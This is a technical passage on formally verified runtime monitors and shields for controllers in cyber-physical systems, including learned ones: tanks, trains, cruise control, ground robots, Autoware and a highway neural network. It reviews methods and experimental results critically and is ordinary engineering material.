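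Precision is normally the share of alarms that are justified, and recall the share of real deviations that cause an alarm. By those definitions, the aircraft monitor raised no false alarms but missed about one deviation in five. Some misses are unavoidable, because a deviation smaller than the sensor error looks just like ordinary sensor error. The tank monitor's false alarms are harder to explain, because a step that follows the model, measured by a gauge within its specification, should always pass. They must come from something other than the logic, such as rounding or the way the simulation classified borderline steps.

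These figures come from simulations of the three models with the shortest monitors. For road traffic and the robot, the evaluation shows that the method can produce a monitor, but not how often that monitor would interrupt a working system.

### What a long formula costs

Even at this length, evaluation time grows only in proportion to the number of operations. A processor performing a million of these operations per second, which is slow by current standards, would evaluate the robot's monitor in about 11 milliseconds. Interval arithmetic would multiply that by a small factor, but a controller that decides ten times per second could still use the monitor.

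A monitor that handles quantifiers while the system runs has less time to spare. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) tested one on simulated drones, with 100 runs in each of two scenarios. When the drone had to avoid others nearby, the monitor analysed each new segment of data well within the control interval of 0.1 seconds. In the altitude scenario, one requirement contained quantifiers and covered a history of more than 600 segments, or about 20 seconds. Checking it together with the scenario's two other requirements was too slow for control decisions, but fast enough to warn someone. The long history causes part of the delay, so the comparison doesn't show how much the quantifiers add. A ModelPlex monitor avoids both sources of delay, since it has no quantifiers left and compares only two consecutive states (plus two stored bounds in the rolling version).

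Long formulas are harder for people than for processors. At ten operators per line, the robot's monitor would fill more than a thousand lines, and no reviewer could tell by reading them whether a sign was wrong. Even much shorter machine-generated formulas need explaining. *CESAR* (2023) presents a method for computing control envelopes automatically. It prints the tool's solutions for examples such as a train, a parachute and a power plant's coolant system, with notes that had to be written by hand to explain what each expression means.

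A reviewer of the robot's monitor can instead check the model, the safety condition and the assumed sensor error, which are far shorter than the formula, and rely on the proof to connect them to it. This works for deciding whether to trust the monitor but helps less with explaining an alarm. Each line of the tank's original monitor has a meaning, so a failed comparison shows whether the flow was out of bounds or the water moved differently than expected. Elimination combines bounds from different parts of the model, so a failed comparison between two of them may not point to a single cause.

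The best way to avoid a long formula may be to start with fewer unknowns. Prebet and colleagues do this for their highway network by making assumptions about the surrounding program.

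## Learned cruise control: monitoring during training and when the model itself is uncertain

The monitors described so far run alongside a finished controller. A controller trained by reinforcement learning also has to act while it learns, and early in training it tries many actions that would cause a crash on a real road. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) therefore uses the monitors during training too. Its method, Justified Speculative Control (JSC), keeps the learner inside the control envelope as long as the car behaves like the model.

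### The algorithm

JSC repeats this cycle:

```
if the last step fits the model:          /* model monitor */
    choose among the permitted actions    /* controller monitor */
else:
    choose among all actions
act, read the new state, learn from the result
```

In the first branch, JSC works as a shield, a component that lets a learned controller choose only among permitted actions. A fallback controller would instead replace a bad decision with one fixed alternative. Prebet and colleagues point out that a neural network often gives a probability for every action, so when its first choice is unsafe, a shield can take the most probable permitted action.

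Fulton and Platzer test JSC on adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to the car ahead. The model's variables are the gap between the cars and the rate at which the gap changes. The following car can brake, speed up or, if both cars are equally fast, keep its speed. The model always permits braking, but it permits speeding up only if the gap will still be large enough for braking after the longest possible cycle.

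For example, let the gap shrink at 4 metres per second, let braking or speeding up change that rate by 2 metres per second every second, and let a cycle last at most one second. If the follower speeds up for a full cycle, it gets 5 metres closer and then closes in at 6 metres per second. Braking takes another 9 metres, so the controller monitor requires a gap of at least 14. (As printed, the model never resets its clock, so its runs would end after one second in total. This is presumably a slip.)

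Fulton and Platzer prove that, for any learning algorithm, every state the learner reaches during and after training is safe if the environment always behaves as modelled. There must also be at least one permitted action in every state, which braking provides here. But when the environment always fits the model, the model monitor never fails and the second branch never runs, so the theorem gives no guarantee about the free choice in that branch.

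### Free choice or fallback

The argument for free choice is that the model's list of safe actions is no longer reliable once the model has turned out to be wrong. In slides on the method, Fulton and Platzer give an example in which the model omits an obstacle, so an action listed as safe ends in a crash. Forcing the car to take that action would be worse than letting it try something else. The phrase "justified speculation" in the method's name refers to trying other actions in this situation.

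The same doubt applies to a fallback controller, as in the leaking tank, so neither design has a guarantee after a model violation. Still, braking is often sensible even when the model is slightly wrong. In the cruise-control example, suppose a fault makes the gap suddenly drop from 8 metres to 6. Braking needs only 4 metres, so a car that falls back to braking can stop in time. JSC instead removes its restrictions at this point. If the learner then speeds up for one second, the gap shrinks to 1 metre, but the car needs 9 metres to brake.

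False alarms are also more harmful in JSC. Fulton and Platzer's model monitor for a simple car doesn't allow for sensor error, so with a real sensor it would raise a false alarm at almost every step, like the tank's first monitor. A system that falls back to braking would then brake far too often, but JSC would leave the learner almost unrestricted.

The learner can also remain free to take forbidden actions after the fault has ended. The model monitor checks the last action as well as the car's motion, so if the learner takes a forbidden action, the next check fails even if the car moved exactly as predicted. The learner then stays free for another cycle.

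Always falling back can reduce performance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports tests of a shield that hands over to a backup controller. On the cartpole2 task, the shielded system was safe in all tests but earned an average reward of 30.7. Constrained Policy Optimization, a training method that takes safety limits into account without enforcing them at every step, earned 152.0 and was safe with a probability of 0.98. On the cartpole task, both methods earned 200 and were always safe. The paper attributes such differences to the quality of the backup controller and the size of the region in which it is known to work.

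In a simulator, where crashes do no harm, free choice lets the learner gain experience outside the model. On a road, falling back seems the better default if the fallback is as robust as braking. Free choice makes more sense there when the fallback is visibly failing.

### The cruise-control experiments

The experiments from 2018 are small and mainly of historical interest. Fulton and Platzer used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each state. They trained the learner for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps, with and without JSC, then ran each learned controller from 12,848 starting states, excluding those where even full braking would have ended in a crash. In a second test, the simulator reduced the gap by 2 units with a probability of 5 percent, a change the model doesn't allow for. The table shows the results after 100,000 training steps.

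| Environment | Method | Crashes | Falls behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the model | JSC | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Fits the model | Q-learning alone | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Sudden gap changes | JSC | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Sudden gap changes | Q-learning alone | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

JSC prevented every crash in the first test, as the theorem requires. However, the car mostly avoided crashes by losing the car ahead, which it did from 96 percent of starting states. Fulton and Platzer's table shows more than five times as many such cases with JSC as with ordinary Q-learning, although they write that JSC led to fewer. JSC did follow steadily more often. The comparison is weak, though, because Q-learning alone crashed from more than 80 percent of starting states however long it trained.

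In a third test, a modified version of JSC rewarded the learner for returning to states that fit the model after a model violation. When gap changes had a probability of 5, 25 and 50 percent, the original version crashed from 3, 18 and 41 starting states, respectively, and the modified version from 2, 16 and 34 (the slides give 24 instead of 34). None of the tests compared free choice with braking after a violation, so they don't show which is better.

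### Several models instead of one

A wrong model is less of a problem if the engineer can list the ways in which it might be wrong. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof, controller monitor and model monitor. What the running system cannot observe is which of them is true. Their method, μlearning (short for model update learning), works like this:

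```
remove every model that the last step does not fit
find the actions that all remaining models permit
choose one of them, act, learn from the result
```

A train that has to stop before a fixed point makes a good small example. The condition for accelerating comes from Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*. With speed v, acceleration A, braking strength B and at most T seconds between decisions, the train may accelerate if the distance to the stopping point is at least

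v·T + A·T²/2 + (v + A·T)²/(2B).

The first two terms are the distance covered while accelerating, and the last is the braking distance afterwards. Let the train travel at 20 metres per second, with A = 1 and T = 1. The engineer doesn't know whether the rails are dry or wet, so there are two candidates:

| Candidate | Braking strength (m/s²) | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to accelerate first |
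|---|---|---|---|
| Dry rails | 1 | 200 m | 241 m |
| Wet rails | 0.5 | 400 m | 461.5 m |

At 430 metres from the stopping point, the dry model permits acceleration but the wet model doesn't, so the train has to brake. One second later, its speed should be 19 metres per second on dry rails and 19.5 on wet ones. If the reading is 19, the computer removes the wet model. About 410 metres remain, and under the dry model, accelerating from this speed requires only 219.5 metres, so the train may accelerate again. If the reading is 19.5, only the wet model remains and the train has to keep braking.

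JSC with only the dry model would have failed on wet rails. It permits the train to accelerate with 430 metres left. A second later, the train is travelling at 21 metres per second with 409.5 metres left, but needs 441 metres to stop. The model monitor would have raised no alarm, because braking strength has no effect on a train that is accelerating. The monitor could detect the problem only once the train braked, which would be too late.

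### When the true model is missing

The safety theorem for μlearning assumes that one of the candidates is the true model. Every step that happens is consistent with the true model, so the computer never removes it. The true model therefore permits every chosen action, and the proof for that model covers the whole run. The theorem also requires all remaining models to share at least one permitted action in every state. The two train models do, since both permit braking. But if one model required a car to swerve left and another required it to swerve right, the shield would have no action to allow.

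Wet leaves might reduce the braking strength to 0.3. The speed after one second is then 19.7, and the computer removes both models. The algorithm as printed allows any action that passes the check of every remaining model, so with no models left it allows every action, and the learner is as unrestricted as in JSC. The train can no longer stop in time, since it needed 667 metres to do so. But if it keeps braking, it passes the stopping point at about 12 metres per second instead of 20 or more. An engineer could add a rule that the train brakes whenever no model is left.

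Sensor noise can produce the same result even when the true model is on the list. On dry rails, a speed reading of 19.02 fits neither candidate exactly. Both models therefore need an allowance for measurement error, as the aircraft model did, which means the computer takes longer to tell them apart. If speed readings may be off by 0.3, one second of braking may not distinguish dry from wet rails. Comparing readings three seconds apart is enough, because the expected speeds then differ by 1.5 and the errors can account for at most 1.2.

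An active version of μlearning gathers evidence on purpose by favouring actions for which the remaining models predict different results, much as a train driver might test the brakes long before the station. Fulton and Platzer prove that the list of models almost surely shrinks to the true one if, in every state, each wrong model can be exposed by some action that is safe under all models. This is a strong requirement because it must hold in every state, and braking a stationary train, for example, gives no information about its brakes.

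In the main experiment, the learner again controlled a car in traffic, but its acceleration commands were multiplied by an unknown factor that stayed constant within an episode and could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps, μlearning had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than JSC, and earned more reward. In another simulation, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian who might or might not step onto a crosswalk. The algorithm restored the full list of models when the car moved to the second task, because evidence about the other car doesn't help predict the pedestrian.

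These results support the theorem only for simulations in which its main assumption holds. Fulton and Platzer also translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the proofs may not apply to the Python code if they made an error in the translation.

Fulton and Platzer provide transformations that change a model and its proof script together, which saves the work of writing and proving every candidate separately. One adds a disturbance to the motion and adjusts the controller's conditions to match. Another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle. They make long lists of candidates practical, but a finite list can't include every possible value of a continuous quantity like braking strength. If the list contains only 0.5 and 1 and the true value is 0.8, neither model is correct.

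### Estimating the unknown while running

Feng and colleagues replace the list with one model that contains the unknown quantity as a symbol. The engineer proves the model safe for every value within bounds that are not yet specified. While running, the system sets these bounds from measurements, and the control envelope widens as the bounds tighten. The prover must also show that tighter bounds can only make the invariant easier to satisfy, so that new measurements never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

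If measurement errors are normally distributed, no fixed Δ covers them all, so the guarantee holds only with some probability. Suppose the engineer knows that the train's braking strength is at least 0.5, and a sensor measures it with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the engineer accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the new bound is wrong, the bound must be about 4.75 standard deviations below the measurement. A single reading of 0.8 then gives a bound of only 0.325, which is worse than the known 0.5. But averaging several readings divides the margin by the square root of their number. If 25 readings average 0.8, the bound rises to 0.705, and the assumed stopping distance from 20 metres per second falls from 400 to 284 metres.

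Each such estimate uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the engineer accepts. When the budget runs out, the system keeps its current bounds. Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run, however long, is safe with probability at least one minus the budget.

A learned component decides when to use the budget and how to weight the readings. It could bias the result, for instance by taking a hundred readings and keeping only the most favourable. To prevent this, the system shows the component which readings exist but not their values, and never uses the same reading in two control cycles.

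The unknown can also vary from place to place. In one train model, the slope of the track is unknown, but the engineer sets a limit on how much its effect can change per metre. A measurement then gives a tight bound where the train took it and a looser one further along the track.

Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulations of trains, of a robot that has to find a bridge at night, and of an aircraft that has to avoid another. The table compares an unshielded learner with two shielded ones, only one of which updated its bounds. Its figures are averages over three training runs.

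| Simulation | Reward, no shield | Reward, updated bounds | Reward, fixed bounds | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly line | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train, irregular tracks and precise sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train, regular tracks and noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot and bridge | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Two aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

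Neither shielded learner crashed. The theorem predicts this for simulators that satisfy its assumptions, so the rewards are more informative than the crash counts. Updating the bounds recovered roughly half to nearly all of the reward lost to a fixed shield, and the task in the bridge simulation was possible only with these updates. The robot learned to walk to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

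The additional computation took less than 15 percent of the training time. The proofs took some expertise, but not much. The tool generated 32 statements for the four case studies, and 27 of them needed little or no human help to prove. An experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

Unlike JSC, this shield replaces a rejected action with a fallback, such as full braking. But it assumes that the train's position and speed are known exactly, and it has no model monitor. The missing monitor matters because the system replaces a bound only when it finds a tighter one. If the train's brakes overheat and their strength drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the shield still assumes at least 0.705. It may then let the train get within 284 metres of the stopping point at 20 metres per second, when it needs 333 metres to stop. An engineer could add a model monitor to detect the change,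 or model the braking strength as varying at a limited rate.

### Learned dynamics and changing requirements

Other recent shields need less hand-written modelling but guarantee less. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) infers the hidden dynamics with a model trained on recorded data and rejects actions whose predicted outcome is too uncertain. Its theory bounds the average rate of safety costs but does not rule out violations, and in simulations it reduced violations without eliminating them. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines shields for systems whose transition probabilities are uncertain. Such a shield uses only an abstract version of the state and a memory of earlier observations to decide how the learner may randomize between actions.

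Sometimes the dynamics are known but the safety requirement isn't. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, study a robot that discovers obstacles only when they come within range of its sensors. They compute a shield for each possible obstacle in advance and combine the relevant ones as the robot moves, which was up to five times faster than computing a new shield each time. If a new shield doesn't cover the robot's current position, the robot keeps the old one until a new one does. This is safe because every shield treats everything beyond the sensors' range as unsafe, so it keeps the robot inside the area it has already observed.

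## A ground robot and Autoware: from monitor formula to running software

A monitor formula is a statement about real numbers, which a computer can't run directly. The computer stores numbers with limited digits, so a result may be slightly off or too large to store. Sensor readings pass through driver software and arrive late. A programmer translating the formula by hand, as Fulton and Platzer did for their Python monitors, can get a sign wrong, and the compiler that turns the program into machine code can have bugs. Any of these can make the running monitor accept a step that the formula rejects.

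VeriPhy, a tool by Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), closes most of these gaps with a chain of proofs. It takes a proved hybrid program and produces machine code for the monitors and the fallback. Mitsch and Platzer name it as a way to turn their own monitors into machine code.

### From the proved model to a sandbox

The main example is a small robot that drives towards an obstacle. Its distance from the obstacle is d, its top speed is V, and it decides at least every ε seconds:

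```
( ( ?d ≥ ε·V; v := *; ?0 ≤ v ≤ V    /* drive, if there is room */
  ∪ v := 0 );                       /* or stop */
  t := 0;
  { d′ = −v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ ε }
)*
```

The controller monitor accepts a new speed v⁺ if v⁺ = 0, or if v⁺ ≤ V and d ≥ ε·V. It also checks that the decision resets the clock and leaves the distance unchanged. With V = 25 centimetres per second and ε = 0.22 seconds, the robot may drive only if the obstacle is at least 5.5 centimetres away. This also applies at lower speeds, because the condition uses V instead of the chosen speed.

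As with the tank, a model monitor that required exactly d⁺ = d − v·t⁺ would be too strict for a real sensor. VeriPhy instead uses the looser condition from the safety proof:

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ d⁺ ≥ v·(ε − t⁺)

The monitor only requires the remaining distance to be enough for the rest of the cycle. Suppose the robot is 50 centimetres from the obstacle and drives at full speed for 0.2 seconds. The equation predicts a distance of 45 centimetres, but the monitor accepts anything from 0.5 centimetres up. If someone puts a box 10 centimetres in front of the robot, the monitor raises no alarm, and none is needed because the robot can still stop. The drawback is that the monitor provides less information about whether the model is accurate.

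VeriPhy combines both monitors with the fallback in a loop called a sandbox:

```
ask the controller for a decision
if the controller monitor accepts it, send it to the motors
else send the fallback's decision, v = 0
read the sensors
if the model monitor accepts the readings, repeat
else leave the loop and report a violation
```

KeYmaera X proves that the sandbox inherits the safety of the original model. After a reported violation, the user's code takes over, with no guarantee of safety.

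### Comparisons that come out "unknown"

Rounding can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose the robot is 5.4 centimetres from the obstacle and its program rounds down to whole centimetres. Both the distance d and ε·V = 5.5 become 5, so the check d ≥ ε·V passes. At full speed, the robot then covers 5.5 centimetres before its next decision and hits the obstacle.

Interval arithmetic prevents this. Both quantities now have the bounds 5 and 6. The check is definitely true only if the lowest possible distance is at least the highest possible ε·V, which isn't the case here because 5 is less than 6. The check isn't definitely false either, so the result is "unknown" and the sandbox stops the robot. Bohrer and colleagues prove that whenever the interval calculation gives "true" or "false", the formula over real numbers has the same value.

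This caution leaves some true comparisons unknown. In slides by Bohrer and colleagues, π is known only to lie between 3 and 4, and e between 2 and 3. With these bounds, π < e + 3 is true and π < e is false, but π < e + 1 is unknown, even though 3.14 is less than 3.72. An unknown part doesn't always make the whole formula unknown. For example, if the controller decides to stop, the condition v⁺ = 0 is true, and the controller monitor accepts the decision whatever the distance is.

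VeriPhy's bounds are 32-bit integers, which can't exceed about 2.1 billion. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a product of 3 billion typically wraps around to about −1.3 billion, and every distance would then pass the check. VeriPhy instead replaces a result that is too large with infinity, so the check fails.

Bohrer and colleagues avoid most rounding on the robot by measuring speed in millimetres per second, time in milliseconds and distance in micrometres, so speed times time gives a distance without conversion. The longest distance in their tests, 75 centimetres, needs only 20 of the 32 bits.

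VeriPhy's formulas use addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the tank's bound f ≤ (m − x)/ε would have to be rewritten as f·ε ≤ m − x. *Computer-Assisted Verification of Four Interval Arithmetic Operators* (2020) deals with floating-point numbers and includes division. It aims to verify that the computed interval contains every possible true result and that the code detects division by zero.

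### Machine code and remaining assumptions

The sandbox becomes a program in CakeML, a language whose compiler has a correctness proof. The compiler produces code for common processors, such as the robot's ARM chip. The program clears unused memory after every cycle, because a longer cleanup at an unpredictable moment could delay a decision beyond ε.

The program interacts with the outside world through six functions that the user has to supply, including one that reads the sensors and one that sends commands to the motors. The safety theorem assumes that these functions work correctly and that the sensor readings are exact.

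Bohrer and colleagues note that wider intervals could represent sensor error. A check that came out true would then hold for every distance compatible with the reading, as a contraction requires. But the controller monitor also contains the condition d⁺ = d, and comparing two wide intervals for equality gives "unknown" even if they are identical. The robot would never drive unless an engineer first reformulated that condition.

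The chain also relies on two general-purpose theorem provers, some definitions that Bohrer and colleagues translated by hand from one prover to the other, and an external solver for arithmetic. It relies much less on KeYmaera X, because a separate program that has been proved correct rechecks the exported proofs. Rechecking takes 6.5 seconds for the robot. According to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, later work made the approach more robust and extended it to more kinds of models.

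In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) instead narrow a control envelope for cars to one controller, prove that this controller does nothing the envelope forbids, and compile it to Python in a way that preserves the safety proof. This method produces a new controller, so it doesn't help with a network that already exists. However, they also derive monitors from the model and use them in simulations to measure how close a test comes to a dangerous situation.

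### The robot in front of an obstacle

Bohrer and colleagues tested the machine code on a GoPiGo3, an inexpensive robot with two motors and a laser distance sensor that can be off by 3 centimetres. A control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly to read the sensor, so the monitor's calculations added little time. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 centimetres per second.

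One controller stopped the robot in time on its own and triggered no alarm. A second was designed to jump to top speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. The robot also stopped when the obstacle moved towards it and followed when the obstacle moved away.

In simulations, Bohrer and colleagues added larger sensor errors and an obstacle that moved maliciously. The model monitor detected both. They write that braking then kept the simulated robot safe, although their plot caption mentions collisions caused by the environment.

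These tests show that the machine code runs fast enough and intervenes at the right moment. They give little evidence of how often it would intervene unnecessarily, because the article shows individual runs and gives no alarm rates. The real robot also doesn't meet the assumption of exact sensing. Bohrer and colleagues allowed for sensing errors with a hand-chosen margin of about 3 centimetres. This margin doesn't help when the sensor misses the obstacle completely, and the sensor's typical detection rate was only about 94 percent.

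### Cars that follow waypoints

A robot that drives in a straight line and can stop almost instantly is much simpler than a car. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) therefore applied VeriPhy to a vehicle that steers, accelerates and brakes. A planner gives it a series of waypoints, each with a speed range. The vehicle must stay within a fixed tolerance of the planned arc and reach each waypoint at a speed in the given range.

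The condition for accelerating is similar to the train's, except that the vehicle only has to slow down to the upper speed limit, v_h. With speed v, acceleration a, braking strength B, at most T seconds between decisions and tolerance r, the distance to a waypoint straight ahead must be at least

v·T + a·T²/2 + ((v + a·T)² − v_h²)/(2B) + r.

For example, suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a waypoint with a speed limit of 5 metres per second, and a = 1, B = 4, T = 0.1 and r = 1. The car may accelerate if the waypoint is at least 11.6 metres away. On a curve with a radius of 10 metres, the waypoint must be at least 13.9 metres away, because the path along the inside of the curve is shorter.

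Bohrer and colleagues also prove that the vehicle can still reach its waypoint as long as it is moving and the waypoint is ahead. This second proof rules out a safe but useless monitor that always makes the car stand still. Neither proof covers collisions, which depend on the planner's choice of waypoints.

They tested the monitors in AirSim, a car simulator with more realistic physics than the model, with a tolerance of 1 metre. One automatic controller switched between steering fully left and fully right. The others steered more smoothly, and amateur human drivers provided a comparison. The controller monitor rejected at most 4.7 percent of decisions on any course. The model monitor failed much more often:

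| Driver | Medium turns | Tight turns | Wide curves at high speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full left or full right | 36.8% | 18.6% | did not finish |
| Smooth steering, slowest version | 8.2% | 4.0% | 66% |
| Smooth steering, fastest version | 14% | 11% | 66% |
| Human | 41.3% | 21.1% | 48% |

Bohrer and colleagues report no safety violations and write that the guarantees applied most of the time. The second claim holds for the first two courses, but on the third, the automatic cars were outside the model about two-thirds of the time. They had no accidents there, but the proof did not guarantee that while they were outside the model. The simulator also had no sensor errors, so a real car would probably violate the model more often.

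### The controller in Autoware

Autoware is open-source driving software used in research and on real vehicles. One part plans a path, and a separate controller turns that path into steering and acceleration commands. Ishii (2026) adapted the waypoint model to this controller in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*.

Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove the same two properties for the adapted model: the car stays near its arc and meets the speed range at the waypoint, and it can still reach the waypoint. The earlier proofs relied on prover commands that no longer exist, so Ishii had to redo them from scratch. The new proofs don't cover Autoware's code, which includes filters and calculations with past values that would be hard to model.

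Monitoring must check whether the code stays within the proved model. For each stretch towards a waypoint, a script checks the starting conditions, then checks at every step that the car is near its arc and that its acceleration is permitted. If every check passes and the car moves according to a standard simplified model of steering, the stretch is a run of the proved model.

The script reads the car's position, heading and speed, the commanded steering and acceleration, and the waypoint's position and target speed. Unlike a noisy speed or a hidden turn rate, the target speed was unobservable only because Autoware's controller didn't publish it to other programs, so Ishii changed the controller's code to do so. The actual effect of the steering and acceleration commands remains hidden, and the script has no separate allowance for sensor error.

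Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, each in a simple simulator and in AWSIM, which has more detailed physics. The simulations produced roughly 2,700 stretches in the first and 2,000 in the second. With a speed tolerance of 0.8 metres per second, the results were:

| Simulator | Position tolerance | Starting conditions not met | No alarm, reached | Alarm, reached | No alarm, missed | Alarm, missed |
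|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.2 m | 9.4% | 83.9% | 1.1% | 0% | 5.7% |
| AWSIM | 0.2 m | 11.2% | 77.3% | 1.2% | 0% | 10.3% |
| Simple | 0.05 m | 9.5% | 63.9% | 6.6% | 0% | 20.1% |
| AWSIM | 0.05 m | 12.7% | 43.7% | 3.8% | 0% | 39.8% |

The car never missed a waypoint without an alarm at any tolerance Ishii tried. The proof does not guarantee this. It shows only that some sequence of permitted accelerations leads to the waypoint, so a car could pass every check and still stop short of it. The result is therefore evidence only about this controller in these simulations.

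At a tolerance of 0.2 metres, about 84 percent of the alarms in the simple simulator and 90 percent in AWSIM came from stretches where the car missed the waypoint. Ishii concludes that the controller is accurate to about 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 metres per second.

The script analyses recordings, so it can't stop a car. Ishii considers it fast enough to run while driving but leaves that to future work. Ishii also wrote the script by hand in Python, and it lacks VeriPhy's chain of proofs.

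### Replacing the controller with a learned one

The Autoware controller isn't learned. It steers along an arc through a point ahead on the path and sets the acceleration with a standard feedback formula. VeriPhy's test controllers and the automatic drivers in AirSim weren't learned either.

As with any control envelope, the models and proofs also apply to a neural network with the same outputs. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes this as a way to get guarantees for systems with machine learning without verifying their full complexity. However, the measured accuracy and alarm rates don't carry over to the network. In AirSim, abrupt steering caused more than four times as many model violations as slow, smooth steering on the two courses that both controllers finished, so a network with jerky outputs might violate the model much of the time.

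VeriPhy's assumptions about the controller are also harder to satisfy when the controller is a network. The sandbox waits for the controller's output before it checks anything, so if the network takes too long, the robot continues at its old speed and neither monitor runs in the meantime. An engineer would have to add a time limit, like the one in Sha's sorting example. VeriPhy also assumes, but does not enforce, that the network's software cannot overwrite the monitor's memory.

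The waypoint model needs a planned path with target speeds. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may have no such plan, in which case its monitor would need a different model.

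## A neural network on the highway: a monitor without clock or acceleration readings

Prebet and colleagues apply ModelPlex to an actual neural network controller. Their model is an entry for the ABZ 2025 case study challenge, in which a network trained by reinforcement learning drives a car on a simulated highway. Unlike the waypoint models, theirs needs no planned path. The network takes the positions and speeds of nearby cars as input and scores three actions: brake, idle (keep the current speed) and accelerate. It has no clock and receives no accelerations, but the monitor that ModelPlex derives contains variables for both. Most of the work is removing those variables without changing which decisions the monitor accepts.

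### Two cars in one lane

The network controls one car, the ego car, which follows another car in the same lane. The ego car has position xₑ, speed vₑ and acceleration aₑ, and the car ahead has xₒ, vₒ and aₒ. The model treats both cars as points, so a collision means that the gap, xₒ − xₑ, is smaller than the car length L. One cycle looks like this:

```
( aₒ := *; ?(−B ≤ aₒ ≤ A);             /* any acceleration for the car ahead */
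  ( controller  ∪  ?(t < tₑ + T) );    /* decide now, or wait if time is left */
  correct aₑ and aₒ;                   /* no reversing, no speeding */
  { xₑ′ = vₑ, vₑ′ = aₑ, xₒ′ = vₒ, vₒ′ = aₒ, t′ = 1
    & t ≤ tₑ + T ∧ 0 ≤ vₑ ≤ V ∧ 0 ≤ vₒ ≤ V }
)*
```

The clock t never stops, and tₑ is the time of the ego car's last decision. The ego car makes a decision at least every T seconds, at regular or irregular intervals. The car ahead may change its acceleration any number of times between these decisions, because the second line lets the loop repeat without a new one. The third line sets a car's acceleration to zero when the car has braked to a standstill or reached the speed limit V. The ego car's controller doesn't detect this change until its next decision.

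The braking strength is also uncertain. No car brakes harder than B, and the ego car can always brake with at least b, but its actual braking may lie anywhere between the two. (Prebet and colleagues write both as negative accelerations. Positive numbers are easier to read here.)

The gap provably never falls below L, however long the trip lasts. The proof assumes that the cars start at least L apart, that the ego car could avoid a crash by braking immediately, and that its controller has to decide at once. The second assumption is unavoidable because no controller can prevent a crash if the car is already too close to stop.

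### How much room an action needs

In the worst case, the car ahead brakes as hard as it can from now on. The ego car keeps its chosen acceleration a for a full T seconds and only then starts to brake, with strength b. The action is safe if

gap > L + vₑ²/(2b) − vₒ²/(2B) + (1 + a/b)·(vₑ·T + a·T²/2).

The first three terms add one car length to the ego car's braking distance and subtract the braking distance of the car ahead. This is the room the ego car needs if it brakes immediately. The last term is the extra room it needs if it waits a cycle before braking. It contains the distance covered during the cycle, multiplied by a factor for the change in speed. If the ego car keeps its speed, the factor is 1. If it speeds up, the factor is larger because braking then starts from a higher speed. If it brakes with strength b, the factor is 0 because the car is already braking as the worst case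 requires.

Two situations need a different formula. If a car is braking harder than b, it may not be able to sustain that, so the condition still assumes braking at only b. If a car brakes more gently than b but stops within the cycle, it won't have to brake harder later, so the condition uses its actual stopping point.

The condition compares the cars' positions only now and after both have stopped, which would not be enough in general. Suppose the ego car travels at 30 metres per second and brakes at 10 metres per second squared, while the car ahead travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. They need 45 and 50 metres to stop, so if they start 5 metres apart, the condition predicts a final gap of 10 metres. But after two seconds the ego car would have covered 40 metres and the other only 18, so they would already have crashed. The model excludes this case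 because the braking it assumes for the car ahead is at least as strong as the braking it assumes for the ego car. Under this assumption, once the gap starts to shrink, it does not grow again, so it is smallest either now or after both cars have stopped.

Prebet and colleagues also prove a version for an ego car driving ahead of the other car, where the fallback is to accelerate instead of brake. The formula is the same for an observer moving at the speed limit V, because accelerating cars approach the observer's speed just as braking cars approach a standstill. If V is 40 metres per second and both cars accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, an ego car starting at 20 metres per second falls 40 metres behind the observer before it reaches the limit, and a pursuer starting at 30 falls only 10 metres behind. The ego car therefore needs a lead of 30 metres plus the car length. The network's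 monitor covers only the case where the ego car is behind.

### From accelerations to scores

The controller in the first model chooses an acceleration. If the choice fails the distance condition, the fallback replaces it with braking. The network instead outputs three scores, y₁ for braking, y₂ for idling and y₃ for accelerating, and other software turns the highest score into an acceleration. If there is a tie, the slower action wins. Prebet and colleagues therefore write a second controller model in this format:

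```
y₁ := *; y₂ := *; y₃ := *;                  /* any scores */
if y₁ wins, aₑ := any value from −B to −b;  /* brake */
if y₂ wins, aₑ := 0;                        /* idle */
if y₃ wins, aₑ := any positive value        /* accelerate */
                  the engine may deliver;
?(braking, or the distance condition holds for aₑ);
tₑ := t                                     /* note the time */
```

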